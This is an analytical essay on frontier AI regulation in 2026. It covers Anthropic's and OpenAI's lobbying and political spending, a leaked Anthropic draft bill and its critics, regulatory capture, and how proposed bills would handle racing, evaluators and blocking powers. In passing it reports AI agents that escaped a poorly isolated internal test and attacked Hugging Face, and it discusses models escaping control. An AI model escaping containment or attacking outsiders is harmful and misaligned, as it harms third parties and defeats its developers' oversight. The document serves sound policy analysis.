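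Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about when federal law should override state laws. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, proposed preempting state laws in return for a federal law that couldn't stop a model's release. Anthropic's public position on state laws is what we would expect from a company that fears the danger, while OpenAI's would suit a company that wanted light regulation at least as well as one that feared the danger.

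### Political spending

Developers' executives and investors have also backed opposing political committees. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its founding donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. It campaigns for a single national AI policy and against candidates it considers hostile to AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

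In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which was set up to oppose Leading the Future and supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. According to the *New York Times*, Meta had by then committed $65 million to its own political committees, mostly to influence state elections.

By these early figures, the money against state regulation was several times the money for it, which is evidence against the idea that the industry is united in seeking rules. But Anthropic's donation is weaker evidence of its sincerity than its size suggests. The gift was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company raised from investors in the same month. A company also benefits from helping to elect legislators who will owe it something, whatever policies it wants.

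Brockman's case is more awkward. In November 2026 he and Altman called for companies to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, yet he had earlier helped fund a campaign against the author of a much weaker law. He may have changed his mind, or he may object only to states making the rules. The second position would also suit a company that wanted no regulation, for as long as Congress did nothing.

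### The leaked draft bill

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic appeared on October 16, 2026, when *Politico* published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

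Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before acting, and no other federal body could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

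The bill would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. So it would have replaced most of what California, New York and Illinois had just enacted, including the Illinois audits that Amodei counts among Anthropic's achievements.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the House draft. His case rests on four points:

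- Evaluators could certify themselves without a license. Bullock raised the same objection as he had to the Illinois audits, that they would compete by being lenient.
- The judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the bill didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
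- Both bills would preempt state frontier laws, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, although Anthropic itself expects AI to advance faster than Congress can legislate.

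Hashim says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These are real concessions from a company that would have to obey them, but they don't make up for a blocking power that officials might rarely be able to use.

The court procedure also differs from the Federal Aviation Administration's, which Amodei had used as a comparison when he introduced the idea. The FAA can ground an airplane immediately when it finds an emergency, and the owner can appeal afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win its case before it could stop the model.

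Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market four months earlier. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. That motive is self-interested, but any developer, honest or not, has a legitimate interest in not losing its product at an official's whim.

Sacks made the opposite criticism of the same draft, which treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. In November he added that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks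 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The arithmetic supports him if the threshold stands alone. Suppose a chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

| Training run | Cost of computing power | $20 million compliance cost, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $5.6 million | 360% |
| 10^26 operations | $56 million | 36% |
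| 10^27 operations | $556 million | 3.6% |

A startup with modest backing can pay $5.6 million to train a model, but not another $20 million to comply with the law. An exemption based on revenue would spare it, as would a sliding scale that imposes the full duties only near the actual frontier.

The two sides' complaints can both be justified, because a single bill could cover many small companies and still make it hard to stop a large one's model. This draft comes closer than any other document in the record to what a self-interested market leader would write.

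### Anthropic's replies

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic, long regarded as the safety-minded AI company, as being on the defensive. A spokesperson had told *Politico* that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", but four days after the leak, the company was promising to rewrite part of it.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the fullest early response, from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposals written as a bill. He said preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that a new version would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. He defended court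 review as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The damage threshold came from California law, and he was willing to reconsider it.

Cimino also said that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. That claim is hard to reconcile with a clause forbidding any other agency to suspend a model, and a court might have had to decide whether the clause or those powers prevailed.

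Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that frontier AI can do irreversible harm, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He added that even the workplace safety law Cimino had compared the draft to lets the government get an emergency order without notifying the company.

On December 7, Amodei replied to a critic in the long post that 凤凰网科技 translates. He said that the team shouldn't have packaged its ideas as what looked like a complete bill and that the language on preemption was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports that he admitted he hadn't read the text.

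He says the draft was a quick attempt to put the June proposals into legal language, not a serious campaign to pass a law. He says he read SB 1047 closely and spent weeks on it, and would have done the same again. But he also says he told the team to go ahead to show Congress that Anthropic meant what it said in public. A document meant to prove the company's seriousness to legislators was surely worth its chief executive's time. The congressional offices that received it could not have known that he had never looked at it.

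Amodei still defended court review. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may approve models too easily, while an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter. Some regulators may well behave this way. The argument supports requiring reasons and evidence, but the agency could provide those shortly after issuing an emergency order. It isn't a reason to make the judge consider the developer's losses but not the victims'.

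He also promised that Anthropic will support the five measures in his November essay, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states may exceed. This clearly reverses the draft's preemption clause, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps the promise. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so stricter bills may soon have a real chance of passing (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

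An earlier report suggests that Anthropic has influence over such bills. In October, unnamed sources told Punchbowl that senators of both parties had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* (2026). The report doesn't reveal whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stricter or weaker, and the two would point to opposite motives.

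### The critics' case

Sacks dared the developers to slow down on their own. He argued that a company that instead asks for an antitrust exemption, a national approval system and duties for its competitors is using the danger to bargain. That argument doesn't depend on the leaked draft. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would leave safety to the developers and use product liability to punish the careless ones. A company would then pay for the harm it caused, and no official could decide who may compete.

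This alternative is coherent and doesn't require guessing anyone's motives, but it has the same weaknesses as liability and as slowing down alone. Sacks also doubts the danger, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic". Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to want new rules, no matter who asks for them.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, wants stricter regulation but distrusts AI developers' requests for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that each proposal also suits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He argues that the government would make everyone adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic could abandon any proposal that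 got in its way.

Karpf expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence even if everyone means well. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator who earns $80,000 at the next desk will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the industry pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they become dependent on its money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Bank supervisors are different, he says, because a government sends them and can impose ruinous fines.

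METR's published criticisms of Anthropic show that its evaluators have not been captured so far. Karpf worries that they will be after years of shared offices and job offers, and a few months of good conduct can't rule that out. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is out of date. In November, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to do so and asked for a law that would compel them.

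Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks that Trump is foolish to reject regulation and that Congress shouldn't let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Critics on the left and right thus both suspect the companies' motives, but Sacks's view implies that Congress should pass fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah's implies that it should write stricter ones without letting the companies dictate them.

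### Why capture theory may fit AI poorly

Amodei says he read the economics of regulation during the fight over SB 1047 to see whether the charge of regulatory capture was fair. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. Several good reasons support his conclusion.

Capture theory works best when a united industry seeks protection from newcomers. The AI industry was split. Its largest companies opposed the strictest bills, and most of its money was spent opposing them. Compliance costs are also a weak barrier when entry is already so expensive. As calculated earlier, spending $20 million on compliance would add 3.6% to the computing cost of a 10^27-operation training run. Any company able to fund the run could cover that too, so rules that apply only at the frontier would do little to protect the leaders.

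The fears also predate the companies' profits. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Researchers with no AI model to sell, such as Bengio, describe many of the same dangers and often want stricter laws than the companies do. Amodei attributes some of the hostility Anthropic has met from parts of the government to its support for regulation, and a company that only wanted favors from officials would have avoided that conflict.

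These arguments answer the charge that developers want to crush startups, but they are weaker against the charge that developers want mild rules of their own design. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, whose main fear about regulatory capture was that it would leave AI with weak regulation or none. Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, though a sincere company also does this when it supplies the first draft. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the leaked bill all fit agenda-setting better than a conspiracy against small firms.

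Proving even this milder charge takes more than showing that a company gained. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that an accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. The shrinking of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act meets the second and third conditions fairly well, if one accepts that the original bills served the public. The companies most responsible were those that opposed the bills. Anthropic's draft might have met all three conditions if Congress had passed it, but Congress didn't, and the company has disowned the draft's preemption clause.

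Legislators don't need to know Amodei's or Altman's motives before they act. They can adopt the leaked draft's security rules and reject its court procedure. If a computing threshold would cover startups, they can raise it and keep the duties it triggers.

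## Which failures the proposed rules would correct

Whatever the companies' motives, legislators have to work out what each proposal would change. By early December 2026 they could compare three plans from developers with three bills in Congress. All six would give the government more information about frontier AI, and all but OpenAI's would let it stop a dangerous model. Only two would limit how fast companies may advance.

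### What the developers proposed

OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI could not block a release or delay it past a statutory deadline, so a developer could publish a serious warning from CAISI and still release the model.

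Other parts of the plan cover what happens inside the company. An independent auditor would check every year whether a large developer was following the safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine its progress toward recursive self-improvement, its internal use of powerful models and its security. Federal agencies would also have to stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized evaluation, which would give developers that want to sell to the government a commercial reason to cooperate.

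The duty to report incidents is narrower, because it covers only "deployed models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so OpenAI's plan would not have required the company to report the attack unless Congress defined "deployed" broadly.

Amodei's June proposal would require outside tests for his four dangers, including cyberattacks and automated research. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only to prevent those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism. In October, Anthropic's leaked draft turned the idea into a court procedure that officials might rarely have been able to use.

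Amodei's November essay keeps risk assessments, tests and audits, and adds three elements: embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. One speed limit is the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next. How much time this gains depends on how useful the new model is to researchers. Suppose they must work with the old model for the first three months:

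| Speed of research with the new model | Time to build the next model with no wait | Time with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as with the old one | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 1 month | 3.7 months |

In the first row, researchers spend three months doing what the new model would have let them do in six weeks, so the wait delays them by only six weeks. In the second row, the wait nearly quadruples the time the work takes. A rule of this kind would therefore slow ordinary progress only modestly but slow runaway progress a lot, which is what its supporters want. But Congress would have to define "much stronger", or a company could build a series of slightly better models and never trigger the wait.

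### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the preemption attempts of 2025.

The FRONTIER Act changed most in how it treats state laws. The July version would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials who wanted to block a model would have to judge the danger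 case by case. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the license Altman proposed in 2023. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organizations would do the testing.

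The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

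Violations would carry civil penalties under the act outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months. Gan's three racing companies complete the whole period of recursive self-improvement in 18 months. If progress is anywhere near that fast, only the emergency orders would take effect early enough to matter.

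### What each proposal reaches

In the table, "acts" means a rule directly changes what a company may do or what it gains by doing it. "Reveals" means the rule only produces information about the problem, and "leaves" means it does neither. The racing column covers the reward for getting ahead of a rival.

| Proposal | Harm to outsiders | Speed | Racing | Risk across firms | Inability to pay | Weak promises |
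|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Reveals | Reveals | Leaves | Reveals in part | Leaves | Acts |
| Anthropic, June | Acts | Reveals | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Acts |
| Amodei, November | Acts | Acts | Acts | Leaves | Leaves | Acts |
| FRONTIER, revised | Acts | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Acts |
| MONITOR | Acts | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Acts |
| SAFE AI | Acts | Acts | Acts | Reveals in part | Leaves | Acts |

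**Harm to outsiders.** Officials who can block a model can take into account harm that its developer would ignore, but they have to act before the harm happens. A check before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development. Even the SAFE AI Act's check before internal use might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test. An evaluator inside OpenAI would have had a better chance of preventing it, because with access to the test's design they might have noticed that the agents were poorly isolated.

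**Racing.** Audits don't change the reward for speed, because a developer pays for them whether it hurries or not. In the two-developer example, each developer gained by accelerating whatever its rival did. The next table gives one developer's payoff under three rules:

| Rule | Rival careful: be careful | Rival careful: accelerate | Rival accelerates: be careful | Rival accelerates: accelerate |
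|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Audit that costs each developer 5 | 55 | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| Charge of 25 for accelerating | 60 | 45 | 30 | 25 |

With the audit, a developer still gets 10 more by accelerating if its rival is careful and 20 more if it isn't. The charge makes being careful the better choice in both cases, so both developers are careful and get 60 each. A speed limit that binds everyone has the same result, as the common rule does in Gan's model, because neither developer can accelerate.

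The power to block can work like the charge if hasty work makes a model more likely to fail its tests. If a developer loses 50 when a release is blocked, and hurrying raises the chance of a block by 50 percentage points, then it loses an average of 25 by hurrying. But if the rule covers only releases, a company could still use the blocked model internally to build the next one, and most of the advantage from recursive self-improvement comes from that internal use.

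**Risk across firms.** Under OpenAI's plan and the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would test every leading model, so it could give them all the same tasks and see whether they make the same mistakes. Private testers could do this too, but only if they pooled their results. Regulators would still need reports from a model's customers to learn what would stop working if it failed.

Rules for single models could increase the shared risk by reducing the number of suppliers. In the example of a hundred banks, where damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the average damage was 26 with four suppliers. If two of the four left the market because they couldn't pass or afford the tests, the average would rise to about 51. The tests would have to halve the remaining models' failure rate to bring the average back to about 26.

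**Weak promises.** All six proposals would turn some promises into legal duties, but the duties differ in strength. Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that the developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed the framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers also give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy, so that the regulator can check what the public version left out.

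### Taxes, insurance and strict liability

None of the six proposals ensures that a developer can pay for a disaster. The power to block a release partly makes up for this, because a company that could never pay for a $10 trillion pandemic can still obey an order not to release a model. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Amodei's lists include compulsory insurance or a tax on harm to third parties, although these measures would address failures that tests and audits miss.

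A tax on speed would work like the charge of 25 in the table, provided it was large enough. A charge of 15 would stop a developer from accelerating alone, but a developer that expected its rival to accelerate would still do so, because it would get 35 by accelerating and 30 by holding back. Officials would also need something to tax. Computing power is the easiest to count, but a general tax on it would also discourage safety research and serving customers.

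Compulsory insurance would work well with the proposed tests, which would give insurers much of the evidence they now lack that developers are taking care. But it couldn't cover losses too large for the world's insurers to pay.

The developers want to keep existing liability law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's position that companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is a negligence rule rather than strict liability, so victims would still have to prove fault. Amodei adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone can't ensure safety.

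His refusal of a shield matters because a shield could remove the legal reason to take precautions beyond those a statute requires. Suppose a law requires $50 million of safeguards, and another $20 million would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The developer has a legal reason to spend the extra $20 million if a court can still find it careless after it complies, but not if compliance is a complete defense. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbors for severe harms, but Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard. Congress would still have to decide who may sue, how careful a developer must be, and whether compliance counts as evidence of care.

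### How regulation could fail

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can gather it. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs, and that their rules can then be burdensome and ineffective. For AI, this objection is stronger against rules that slow development than against rules that require testing. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about what a frontier model can do, so evaluators can go to their offices and examine it. But the businesses and patients who would have benefited from getting a model three months earlier are too numerous and scattered for a regulator to consult them all.

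A second problem is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Amodei thought in 2024 that AI was still at the first stage. Regulators may already be approaching the second stage, if banks come to depend on a few models that officials are afraid to withdraw.

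Amodei proposes writing rules for dangers that have already appeared while preparing to tighten them quickly. OpenAI likewise wants institutions that update their standards as they learn. Khan replies that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Federal law protects against this by requiring an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for its decision. Those steps take time, so a regulator that can adapt quickly will have less protection from capture.

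The measures of recursive self-improvement that OpenAI wants from CAISI don't exist yet, and loss of control has no agreed measure either. CAISI would develop the methods with the developers. Khan thinks whoever defines these benchmarks would have more lasting influence than whoever writes the statute, because the benchmarks determine what counts as dangerous. She would let the companies contribute, but CAISI would publish the methods, outsiders would validate them, and the final decision would stay in public hands.

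The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of this problem by letting CAISI limit inputs instead of capabilities. An official can check whether a company has doubled the computing power it uses for training. But if better methods also double what each chip achieves, the company's effective computing power has quadrupled, and the official would see only the doubling.

Even simple terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. She warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, the public could for a time be protected by neither. OpenAI proposes preemption only once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". That meets her objection if Congress takes "in place" to mean when the system is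 working, not just when the law is signed. The three current bills avoid most of the problem by leaving stronger state laws in force.

According to Khan, the House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. At salaries of $400,000, roughly what Anthropic has advertised for junior jobs, that would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for secure computers. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special authority to hire quickly, but this would not close the pay gap. The best candidates would also come from the companies they would evaluate, so Khan calls for conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the tests itself and might not need a new industry of certified assessors.

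A staff shortage matters most under OpenAI's plan, because developers automatically get permission to release a model if its evaluation is late. The share of models released without evaluation would therefore grow as development sped up. Suppose CAISI can finish 16 evaluations a year and five developers each submit four models. Four of the 20 models would be released unevaluated. If AI speeds up development and each developer submits eight models, 24 of the 40 would be.

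**Favoritism.** The deadline does protect developers from officials who might punish a company they dislike by never finishing its evaluation. This danger is greatest under a licensing law such as MONITOR, where a company has to wait for an official's approval. If officials instead have a power to block, they have to act to stop a company and can be asked for reasons. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, with no due process, shows that the worry is realistic even without a new law.

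The proposers offer several safeguards. Amodei would confine the power to four dangers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and would reserve emergency orders for a "serious and immediate danger". If an evaluation runs late, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release, which would give an overworked agency a few more weeks without letting a hostile one delay a release indefinitely.

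Companies might also move abroad to escape the rules. Moving would do little to get them out of rules on sales, since the EU AI Act already applies to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. A limit on the speed of research is easier to escape because it applies only where the research takes place. Models with published weights are another gap. Khan points out that once other people run copies, the developer can't see what goes wrong with them and so can't report it.

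Developers already abroad are the harder problem. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and that Amodei supports three bills aimed at China's access to chips. How long the lead would last depends on the pace of research. In the earlier example, the 90-day wait sets an American company back 1.5 months per model when the new model doubles the speed of research, and 2.7 months when it multiplies the speed by ten. A six-month lead over a rival that doesn't wait would last four generations of models in the first case and only about two in the second.
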